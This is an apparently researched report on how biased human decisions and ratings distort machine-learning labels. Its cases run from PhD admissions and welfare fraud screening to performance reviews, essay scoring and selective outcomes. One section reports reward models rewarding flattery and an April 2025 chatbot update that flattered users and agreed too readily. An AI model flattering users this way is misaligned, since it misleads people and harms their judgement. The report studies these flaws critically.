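GRADE was a system that scored applicants to the computer science PhD program at the University of Texas at Austin. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, using each application's outcome, admitted or rejected, as the label. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability, with a penalty that sets the weights of less useful features to zero. Of 427 features, 58 kept a nonzero weight.

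Some of those weights reflect factors other than merit. Applicants who wanted to study machine learning or robotics were less likely to get in because the department had limited places and received many well-qualified applications in those areas. The model could only learn this as a mark against the applicant, so if it were used to find good researchers, it would count an interest in machine learning as a weakness.

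One of the most heavily weighted features was the share of earlier applicants from an applicant's last college whom the committee had admitted, adjusted for small numbers. If the adjustment added ten imaginary applicants, one of them admitted, a college with none of its ten applicants admitted would get 1/20, or 5 percent, and a college with five of ten admitted would get 6/20, or 30 percent. The committee's past opinion of a college thus entered the model twice, through the label and through this feature.

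In 2013 the department received 588 applications and admitted 92. GRADE predicted 87.1 percent of the decisions correctly, but a rule that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4 percent of the time, a difference of about 16 applicants. GRADE was more useful for clear cases, because it could identify about half of the rejected applicants while rejecting almost nobody the committee admitted. Reviewers therefore read the middle of the list in full and only checked the top and bottom, which cut the estimated review time from 549 hours to 145.

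A reviewer who agreed with GRADE's score during a check did not need to enter their own, and GRADE's score stood. Physicist Steve Rolston, quoted in Inside Higher Ed, objected that seeing a low score would inevitably bias a reviewer. If so, GRADE's scores influenced decisions from 2013 on, and a model retrained on those decisions would be trained partly on the effects of GRADE's scores.

Waters and Miikkulainen also tried adding gender, ethnicity and national origin as features. Because all three received zero weight, they concluded that the department based its decisions on academic merit. The result suggests that there was no large, direct penalty. But the training method discards weak features, so a zero weight for gender means only that it added too little to the prediction once the model had the applicant's college, grades and letter wording. If the committee undervalued women's colleges,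 or if referees wrote less enthusiastically about women, the bias would be in the weights for college and letter wording.

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, though few people outside it knew until December. After a PhD student criticised GRADE on Twitter, the department tweeted that it had dropped the system because it was aware of the potential to encode bias, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). The university later said that GRADE had become too difficult to maintain. Miikkulainen told The Register that, as far as they could measure, GRADE added no bias. That may well be true, but it doesn't address how biased the committee already was. Nobody appears to have compared scores across demographic groups.

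### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may send the application to investigators. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age.

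The label was what the investigators found, which is closer to the intended outcome than whether a caseworker had been suspicious, but it still relied on human judgment. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher whose group the city consulted, warned that if officials had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that the group commits more fraud.

In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few others do. They had the opposite bias, and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. A model trained on the caseworkers' suspicions would probably have copied that pattern, but Smart Check did not. The biases of an organisation's staff are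 therefore not enough to predict the biases of a model built on its records.

The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had meaningful errors and more to Western applicants with such errors. This made the rates of wrongful flags equal for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But reweighting only changes how often the model flags each group, and cannot identify which of the investigators' findings were mistaken. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in a live pilot in 2023, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system.

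Amsterdam at least had figures to base that decision on. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Franglen's hope of making selection more consistent was reasonable. People who judge the same case twice often give different answers, and different people disagree even more. At Texas, two reviewers of the same PhD application gave scores within 0.2 of each other only about half the time, on a scale of 0 to 5. A model trained on many such judgments estimates the average judgment for each set of features, so most of the random variation cancels out and the model can be more accurate than the people it imitates.

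Psychologists call this bootstrapping. Rorer discussed it in connection with medical education in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*. Goldberg (1970) tested the idea in *Man Versus Model of Man* on 29 clinicians who had used personality test scores to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a linear formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the actual diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' judgments correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated .31.

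Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, also modeled past admissions decisions, using those of the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at .19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the admitted students. A formula that imitated the committee, using only test scores, college grades and the quality of the undergraduate college, correlated at .25 with the same faculty ratings. Dawes also found that such a formula could have rejected 55 percent of applicants without rejecting anyone the committee admitted, much as GRADE did four decades later.

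The gains are small, and there are better options. Dawes returned to both datasets in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) and compared the imitations with two other formulas. One put all the features on the same scale and weighted them equally. The other used weights fitted to the outcome itself and was tested on cases left out of the fitting.

| Correlation with the outcome | Judges | Model of the judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to the outcome |
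|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .34 | .46 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights beat the imitation in both cases, although they require only a view about which features matter and in which direction, not any past decisions. At Oregon they also beat the fitted weights, probably because only about a hundred students were available for the fitting. An organisation can therefore make consistent decisions without copying its old ones.

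Bootstrapping also doesn't remove errors that the judges share, since these survive averaging just as they do among annotators. Removing the judges' inconsistency actually gives their shared bias more influence on the decisions. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same distribution of quality, with a standard deviation of 1. Each judge's inconsistency also has a standard deviation of 1, and every judge marks members of group B down by 0.5.

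| Judges averaged | Correlation of rating with quality | How often an applicant from B ranks below an equally good one from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .70 | 64% |
| 4 | .87 | 76% |
| 25 | .95 | 96% |
| All inconsistency removed | .97 | 100% |

The ratings get more accurate overall, as Goldberg and Dawes would predict. But a perfectly consistent model removes the reasonable chance that a single erratic judge would rate an applicant from group B above an equally qualified one from group A. Replacing a whole panel with one program raises the same concern. An applicant whom one assessor underrated might previously have had a different assessor, but St George's program scored everyone using the same penalties.

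### When experts agree

A better argument than consistency for learning from decisions is that experts may know things the outcome data leave out. Suppose every doctor in a hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and very few of them die as a result. A model trained on deaths will predict that patients with asthma are at lower risk and might recommend sending them home, while a model trained on the doctors' decisions will still recommend intensive care. The doctors' agreement is evidence of what would happen without treatment, which the death records don't contain.

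De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) developed this into a method in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They considered settings such as child-welfare hotlines, where the recorded outcome (for example, whether a child is later removed from home) covers only part of the harm call workers are trying to prevent. Their method estimates how consistently experts would decide each kind of case, even if only one expert saw each individual case. It learns from the experts' decisions where they are consistent and from the recorded outcome elsewhere.

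This is a sensible use of decisions as labels, because it relies on them selectively. Its weakness is that agreement can come from shared prejudice as easily as from shared knowledge. Campbell and Fiske's schoolchildren rated their classmates very reliably but still seem to have been recording a general impression. Agreement is more convincing if the experts worked independently, saw different evidence and could learn from their mistakes. Doctors in intensive care, for example, find out within days whether a patient got worse. By contrast, the assessors at St George's all read the same names on the same forms, and never found out how the people they rejected would have done as doctors.

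### Newer screening tools

In recent work, Isley and colleagues measured how much of a bias in past evaluations a modern model picks up. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored on a scale rather than marked yes or no. They treated these scores as correct, then raised the men's and lowered the women's by a chosen average amount. Without including gender as a feature, they trained models to predict the altered scores from text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document.

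To measure the resulting bias, the researchers rewrote each application in a male and a female version by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The models' preference for the male version grew by about 91 percent of the gap the researchers had added to the labels. If they raised men's scores by one point and lowered women's by one, the preference grew by about 1.8 points. The bias was artificial and the same size for everyone of the same gender, which makes it easier to learn than most real prejudice. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that omitting gender from the features offers almost no protection when the model reads whole applications.

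*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a more hopeful result from a field experiment at a company that let an algorithm trained on its own hiring history choose whom to interview for white-collar jobs. The algorithm's candidates were 14 percent more likely than those chosen by human screeners to pass the interviews and get an offer, and they were more productive once hired. The gains came mostly from non-traditional candidates, such as those from less elite colleges or without a referral.

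Cowgill attributes this to inconsistency in the old decisions. The human screeners were erratic and sometimes interviewed people they would normally reject, so the algorithm could learn from how well those people did. Had the screeners been consistently biased, there would have been no such cases, and Cowgill's model predicts that the algorithm would have preserved the bias or made it worse. The result also depends on having a later and better judgment to learn from, in this case the interview, so it does not apply to a tool trained only to copy the first screener.

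American courts are now considering who is responsible when screening software discriminates. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been turned down every time. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim as a nationwide group. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate or, if they do, whether employers' past decisions are the cause.

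## Ratings assigned by people as labels

The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' experiment scored applicants on a scale. A score gives more information than a yes-or-no decision because it distinguishes an outstanding applicant from one who barely got in. It also doesn't depend on the number of places available. But two people can use the same scale differently, so a score depends partly on who gave it.

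### The parts of a rating

Suppose a manager rates an employee's teamwork from 1 to 5. One can write the rating as a sum:

R = Q + L + H + G + e

Here Q is the quality of the employee's teamwork. L is the manager's leniency, a tendency to rate everyone high or everyone low. H is halo, the influence of the manager's opinion of the employee's other traits. G is a bias for or against the employee's group, and e is noise, such as the manager's mood that day. In the notation Y = Y* + B, Q is the intended outcome Y*, and the other four terms make up the error B.

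Averaging removes only the parts that differ from one rating to the next. Suppose leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 across managers, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Every manager adds 0.3 to the employee's teamwork rating because the employee is a brilliant salesperson, and subtracts 0.2 because of the group the employee belongs to. The table shows how much of each part remains in the average.

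| Part of the rating | One rating | 25 ratings by one manager | One rating from each of 4 managers | One rating from each of 25 managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | ±0.50 | ±0.50 | ±0.25 | ±0.10 |
| Noise | ±0.60 | ±0.12 | ±0.30 | ±0.12 |
| Halo | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Group bias | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Averaging repeated reviews by one manager removes most of the noise but none of that manager's leniency. Averaging reviews by 25 managers removes most of both, but it does not reduce the halo effect or the group bias. These two biases partly offset each other for this employee, but an equally brilliant salesperson from another group would still receive a rating 0.2 higher.

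Many employees have only one supervisor, so one manager's leniency may affect every rating in a team. If the manager of a company's Leeds office rates generously, a model trained on the reviews will learn that working in Leeds predicts good teamwork.

Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, estimated the sources of variation in ratings that 244 supervisors gave to 392 managers in British manufacturing. About two supervisors rated each manager on four areas of performance. Even in an overall score that averaged all of a manager's ratings, only about half of the variation came from differences between managers that the supervisors agreed on. Almost all the rest came from the supervisors.

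Managers' relative strengths across the four areas accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation. A strong halo effect would produce this pattern, as it seems to have done when schoolchildren rated their classmates. But managers who are good in one area may also be good in the others. The half on which supervisors agreed may also include biases they share.

### The reliability ceiling

Researchers usually measure the reliability of performance reviews by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, a widely used 1996 review, reported an average correlation of .52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found a higher average, .65, and a clear difference between managers and other employees.

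Low reliability limits how well any model can appear to predict the ratings. Write a rating as Y = T + e, where T is the part that a second supervisor would repeat and e is the rest. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of Y. If e is unrelated to a predictor X, only T contributes to the covariance between X and Y, so

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(X, T) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so a predictor's correlation with a rating cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability.

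| Estimate | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1996, all jobs | .52 | .72 |
| 2024, all jobs | .65 | .81 |
| 2024, managers | .57 | .75 |
| 2024, other employees | .68 | .82 |

Researchers often divide an observed correlation by this ceiling to estimate what it would be if the ratings were perfectly reliable. For a hiring test that correlates .36 with ratings, the corrected correlation is .50 under the older estimate and .45 under the newer one. The 2024 analysis recommends using the reliability of ratings for the specific job rather than one average for all jobs.

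The ceiling applies only when the error in the rating is unrelated to the features. A model that uses a supervisor's written comments as input can detect that supervisor's leniency and mood, so it may predict the same supervisor's rating better than the ceiling in the table. Reaching the ceiling also doesn't prove that a model is accurate, because T includes any bias that all supervisors share.

The harm from low reliability depends on how an organisation uses the ratings. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, notes that a company choosing a hiring test loses little. With enough data, it will choose the same predictors as it would with reliable ratings, but give them proportionally smaller weights. A company that uses unreliable ratings to set pay, however, will reward some people because their ratings were high by luck.

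### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists use "criterion" for the outcome a hiring test should predict, and "criterion problem" for the difficulty of measuring that outcome. In 1949 Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of selection or training, which corresponds to the intended outcome in this report. Nobody can record the ultimate criterion, so there is usually nothing to check a performance measure against. Gottfredson quotes a researcher who complained in 1957 that people in the field were working very carefully without knowing what they were doing.

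The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes a criterion as deficient if it leaves out an important part of the job and contaminated if it includes something that is not part of the job. Grades in military training can have both faults. They come largely from written tests, so they may leave out skill with equipment and depend more on verbal ability than the job does.

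These faults do the most damage when they involve something the features also measure. If training grades depend too much on verbal ability, a vocabulary test will predict them well, and the armed forces may turn away people who would have been good mechanics.

The council's figures for Marine riflemen show how much the choice of tasks can matter. The Marines tested riflemen on practical tasks and correlated the results with their scores on the aptitude test used to assign recruits to infantry jobs. The last column gives each correlation divided by the task's reliability ceiling.

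| Task | Correlation with aptitude score | Reliability of the task score | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land navigation | .51 | .73 | .60 |
| Communications | .30 | .47 | .44 |
| Firing a rifle | .13 | .45 | .19 |
| Hand grenades | .02 | .25 | .04 |

The aptitude test predicts navigation well and shooting poorly, and unreliable scores explain only a small part of the difference. A criterion that left out shooting would make the test look much better at picking riflemen than it is.

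Objective records of job performance have problems too. Gottfredson reports that critics found supervisors' ratings too subjective, but also objected that sales and production figures cover only part of a job and depend on conditions the worker cannot control. A salesperson with a rich territory may outsell a better colleague with a poor one. A supervisor can allow for the difference in territory, but also introduces their own leniency and bias.

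### Group differences in performance reviews

*A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) combined 74 studies of White raters and 14 of Black raters. On average, White raters scored White employees 0.37 standard deviations higher than Black employees, and Black raters scored Black employees 0.45 standard deviations higher than White employees. The two groups of raters mostly judged different people, so these figures don't show which group rated more accurately. But race had a larger effect on ratings in workplaces where Black employees were a small minority, which is hard to explain by performance alone.

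In *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, McKay and McDaniel later analysed a larger collection of studies and found an average gap of 0.27 standard deviations in favour of White employees. With this gap, the average White employee scores higher than about 61 percent of Black employees. The gap was larger on measures that depend more on cognitive ability.

If supervisors' prejudice caused the gap, it should shrink when researchers use objective measures, but the evidence is mixed. McKay and McDaniel cite one review that found a gap of 0.30 in subjective measures and 0.12 in objective ones. Another found the reverse for job knowledge, with a gap of 0.15 in ratings and 0.55 in tests. Supervisors may not know how much their employees know, or they may raise low ratings of Black employees to avoid legal trouble. The tests may also measure something the job doesn't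 need.

The same rating may mean different things for different groups. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, a review of 25 studies, found that supervisors' ratings were more closely related to measured work performance for Black employees than for White employees. Comparing only average ratings would not reveal this difference.

Changing the rating scale can reduce bias. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* found racial disparities in ratings and income when a platform for gig workers used five-star ratings, but not after it switched to a thumbs up or down. A customer with a mild prejudice might give a non-White worker four stars for a job that would earn a White worker five, but would probably still give both a thumbs up.

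The platform lost little detail, because 85 percent of customers had already been giving five stars, according to Murray, writing for Rice University's business school. Other changes at the same time could have affected the before-and-after comparison, but the researchers also ran online experiments. In these, customers reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-White workers low ratings on the five-star scale. A thumbs up or down rating suits a platform that wants to know whether a job went well, but it would not help a company identify its best worker. A strongly prejudiced customer could also still give a thumbs down to work that deserved a thumbs up.

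### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Knee osteoarthritis can be labeled with either of two human ratings. A radiologist grades the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4, and the patient answers questions about pain, which are scored from 0 to 100. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could have a cause outside the knee, such as stress, or it could come from knee damage that the grade doesn't measure.

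In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each knee's pain score from its X-ray. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested the network on 1,295 other patients. Black patients in the test group reported pain 10.6 points worse than the other patients in that group.

| Severity measure adjusted for | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
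|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction of pain | 6.1 points | 43% |

People differ in how much stress they live with and how they describe pain, which seems to make pain reports a poor label for knee damage. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so if stress leaves no trace on an X-ray, it adds about the same amount to every prediction.

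The main danger is that the network might detect a patient's race from the X-ray and add the average effect of stress for that race, so that part of the 43 percent would have nothing to do with the knee. Pierson's team found that the network still predicted pain better than the grade did within racial and economic groups, so it must have used something in the knee beyond signs of race. But race may still have contributed to some of the 43 percent.

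The radiologist's grade, which its developers based on White British patients decades ago, may leave out features that cause pain in other people. Agreement between radiologists would not reveal this deficiency, and a model trained only to reproduce the grade would learn to ignore the same features.

Pain is the better label for finding damage that hurts, but the network still explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grade. The reduction in the racial gap also depended on the diversity of the training data. Networks trained on a diverse set of patients reduced the gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on the same number of patients but no Black patients.

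The choice of label is less clear for surgery. If surgeons considered only knees with both severe pain and severe damage, replacing the grade with the network's prediction would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11 to 22 percent. Surgeons need to predict how much an operation would help, and neither label measures that. Pierson and colleagues did not follow patients through surgery, so they could not test whether the additional patients would benefit.

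### Essay marks

Testing companies try to reduce leniency and noise by having more than one person score each essay. For the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, at least two trained raters scored every essay in a public collection of 12,100. If two scores were within a point, the company averaged them, and otherwise it brought in a third rater. Developers can use these scores to train or test an automated scorer.

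*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a language model on this collection after training it on 480 other essays. The model put 78 percent of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human raters. But within each band, it scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a 5-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Among essays that people had rated low, the model rated 51 percent of those by European-language speakers as medium, compared with 34 percent of those by East Asian-language speakers.

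Gayed suggests that the model may respond to features of a writer's first language that are unrelated to quality, or that the European-language speakers may write better essays within each band. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap. Of the German speakers' essays, 61 percent were in the high band, compared with 17 percent of the Japanese speakers', so a German speaker's medium essay is more likely to be near the top of the medium band. The raters' original half-point scores would help settle the question, but the public collection contains only the bands.

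A shortage of examples doesn't seem to be the cause. Chinese speakers wrote more of the 480 training essays than any other group, and the model still scored them below average for their band.

A shortage may matter more for American pupils who are still learning English. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines answers to science questions in California. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1 percent of the data, so a model could do well on average while learning almost nothing from them. It might treat the phrasing of fluent pupils as a sign of scientific knowledge.

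Wang and colleagues define bias amplification as the gap between groups in the model's scores minus the gap in the human scores. In an invented example, human raters give a high score to 20 percent of fluent pupils and 4 percent of English learners, a gap of 16 points. If the model gives a high score to 21 percent and 2 percent, the gap is 19 points and the amplification is 3 points. Wrongly high scores raise a group's rate of high scores and wrongly low scores reduce it, so amplification can come from too many high scores for fluent pupils or too many low scores for English learners.

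To reduce the bias against high-scoring English learners, researchers had a language model rewrite high-scoring answers by fluent pupils in the learners' style, and trained a second model to discard rewrites that did not look authentic. Adding the remaining rewrites to the training data reduced the bias about as much as adding real answers did. The method depends on the human scores being correct. If raters had marked learners down for their grammar, the gap in the human scores would remain even if the model did not amplify it.

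General-purpose chatbots can score essays without training on marked examples. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score American school essays and guess, in a separate session, whether each writer was a native speaker. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

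This doesn't prove that recognising a writer changed the score, because essays that are easy to identify as non-native probably contain more unusual grammar, which could affect the score directly. The model's guesses were also less impressive than they look. It was right 75 to 87 percent of the time when it gave a definite answer, but native speakers wrote 75 to 97 percent of the essays, depending on the topic.

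*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Warr that gave ChatGPT 3.5, a much older model, identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. The model gave lower scores when the description suggested a low income or an under-performing public school. Because the writing was the same, the descriptions must have caused the difference. A school can avoid this bias by leaving out such details, but it can't remove the signs of a writer's first language from an essay.

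### Offensive speech and disagreement between raters

Companies that moderate online comments train models on people's judgments of whether a comment is offensive or "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues say that toxicity, like job performance, is a construct that no dataset records directly. One difficulty is that a rater may not know the dialect a comment is written in.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used sets of annotated tweets labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. An expression that is rude in one dialect may be friendly in another, and annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the original ratings were therefore mistakes that better information could correct.

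Disagreement between raters reflects error when they would agree if they had more time or information. Two raters who disagree about whether a comment threatens a named person can usually settle the question by reading the rest of the conversation. In such cases, averaging their answers or asking a better-informed rater moves the label closer to the truth.

Two supervisors can rate the same employee differently and both be right, because one may see the employee mostly with clients and the other may see them managing deliveries. To estimate how much this matters, Jackson and colleagues used figures from assessment centres, where raters watch candidates do several different exercises. Differences in performance between exercises made up 34 to 38 percent of the variation in those ratings. If the same share of the differences between supervisors reflects real differences in performance, the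 reliability of the overall scores rises from about .50 to roughly two-thirds. The assessment-centre figure is only an approximation, but treating every difference between supervisors as error probably understates reliability.

Some questions have no single answer even when everyone has the same information. Suppose a joke offends 50 percent of people in one community and 10 percent in another. If a company labels the joke by majority vote of five annotators, the label will be "offensive" half the time when all five come from the first community and less than 1 percent of the time when all five come from the second. Hiring more annotators from the first community would only measure that community's opinion more precisely.

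The company has to decide whose opinion it wants to predict. This could be the people a comment targets, the readers of a particular forum or the public as a whole. It can then draw annotators from that group and train the model on the share who object to each comment. A majority vote would give a comment the same label whether 51% or 100% of annotators objected.

### Approval ratings for chatbots

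Developers also use ratings to train chatbots. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of comparisons. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The developer wants useful answers, but the label measures a rater's approval, and raters may approve of an answer because it is confident, long or flattering.

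This training makes label bias worse than in ordinary prediction, because it shifts the chatbot toward whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Among answers that score 2 points above average, the expected usefulness is only 1 point above average, and flattery supplies the other point. If the standard deviation of flattery is twice that of usefulness, flattery supplies 1.6 of the 2 points on average.

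OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

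Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model has the same fault as training on their approval, so it could not have exposed the problem.

Later evidence suggests that users have trouble recognising flattery as a fault. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the chatbot more. If the aim is to help people handle a conflict well, the higher ratings in this case went to the worse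 answers.

Replacing human raters with a language model lowers the cost but doesn't remove the bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that use a language model to judge customer-service systems. Suppose system A deserves an average score of 0.70 and system B 0.75, but the judge adds 0.10 to A's score because A's replies are longer. A will then average 0.80, and scoring more replies will only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. The paper proves that when the bias differs between systems, no method can be sure of finding the best one from the judge's scores alone.

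Ao and colleagues' solution is to have people check some of the scores. They give a checked case more weight if their procedure was unlikely to select it. Checking only the doubtful scores and averaging the results would introduce a new error, because doubtful cases are not typical. On a task of sorting customer-support tickets, the method found the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human checks by 90 percent.

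## Outcomes recorded only for the people selected

A college has college grades only for the applicants it admitted. Such labels are called selective because they exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Banks see repayments only from people they lent to, and doctors see test results only for patients they tested. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

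A model trained on selective labels can make wrong predictions even when every label is accurate. If a college trains a model on its admitted students, the model estimates E[Y | X, D = 1], the average outcome Y among admitted applicants (D = 1) with features X. The college needs E[Y | X], the average among all applicants with those features. The two averages can differ when the college chose whom to admit using information it did not record. Suppose 100 applicants have poor grades, an interviewer admits the ten who seem most determined, and eight of them graduate. The model will give every applicant with poor grades an 80 percent chance of graduating, including people like the 90 whom the interviewer rejected.

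If selectors used only recorded features, admitted students have the same average outcome as all applicants with the same features, provided the college admitted somebody with those features. A statistician can then make the admitted students resemble the applicants by weighting each student by the inverse of their chance of admission, so that a student with a one-in-four chance counts as four. But if the college never admits anyone with a GPA below 2.5, it has no students in that range to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels even when selectors had no private information.

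### Five ways a target can go wrong

Guerdan and colleagues separate these problems with a causal diagram of the intended outcome Y*, the proxy Y, the decision D, the recorded features X and the information Z that is available to people but not to the model. X and Z both influence the decision, which may change Y* and Y. They use the diagram to identify five sources of what they call target variable bias.

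| Source | How it arises | Example at a college |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Y differs systematically from Y* | Lenient courses raise a student's GPA |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Tutoring helps a struggling student pass |
| Selective labels | Only the outcome of the decision actually taken is visible | Rejected applicants have no college GPA |
| Selection bias | X or Z influenced past decisions | Few students with low test scores appear in the data |
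| Confounding | Z influenced both the decision and the outcome | Determination impresses an interviewer and also helps a student graduate |

Only measurement error applies when the decision cannot affect the outcome. A moderator's verdict on a comment, for instance, doesn't change how offensive the comment was. In that setting, a person's private information can help, because the person may catch what the model misses. When the decision does affect the outcome, all five can apply, and private information makes the training data harder to interpret.

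What a model should predict depends on the kind of decision. For an opportunity, such as a loan or release on bail, it should predict what would happen if the person got it. For help, such as tutoring, it should predict what would happen without it. Suppose 60 of 100 students would fail on their own, and a tutoring program prevents 40 of those failures. The recorded failure rate is then 20 percent. A model trained on these records would rate the students as fairly low risk, and a college that relied on it might withdraw tutoring from the students who benefit most. The pneumonia patients with asthma likewise looked low risk because doctors had sent them to intensive care.

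### A narrower range of scores

Selection also changes how useful a test appears. If a college admits people by test score, its students' scores will be much closer together than its applicants' scores, so the test will seem to explain less of the difference in their grades. Robert Thorndike, who wrote about the ultimate criterion, gave a standard correction, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set out as

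ρ = r(S/s) / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, ρ is the estimated correlation among applicants, and s and S are the standard deviations of admitted students' scores and applicants' scores. If r is 0.25 and S is twice s, ρ is 0.5/√1.1875, or about 0.46.

The formula follows from splitting the variance in grades into two parts. Among admitted students, the test accounts for 0.25², or 0.0625, of the variance, and everything else accounts for 0.9375. Doubling the spread of scores quadruples the first part to 0.25 and leaves the second unchanged. The test then accounts for 0.25 out of 1.1875, or 21 percent, so the correlation is the square root of 0.21, or 0.46. The straight line relating grades to scores is the same in both cases, so selection on the score alone distorts the correlation but not the slope.

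The correction assumes that the relation between scores and grades is linear over the whole range of scores, including those at which the college admitted nobody. It also assumes that grades scatter equally widely around the line at every score, and that the college selected on this score alone. For example, UC San Diego's correlation of about 0.25 between mathematics grades and placement can't simply be raised to 0.46, because the campus did not select on those grades alone and many of them were at the 4.0 maximum.

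A college that selects on a total of several scores needs a different formula, which uses the spread of the total and the total's correlations with the test and with grades. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, a study of medical schools, used a version for several selection criteria because the schools chose students by both school grades and admission tests.

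Yes-or-no outcomes such as graduation violate the assumption of equal scatter. Pfaffel and colleagues handled such outcomes by fitting a model to the admitted applicants, using it to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants many times, and averaging the results. In their simulations, this was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas. It also estimated the share of all applicants who would have succeeded, which is normally lower than the success rate of admitted students.

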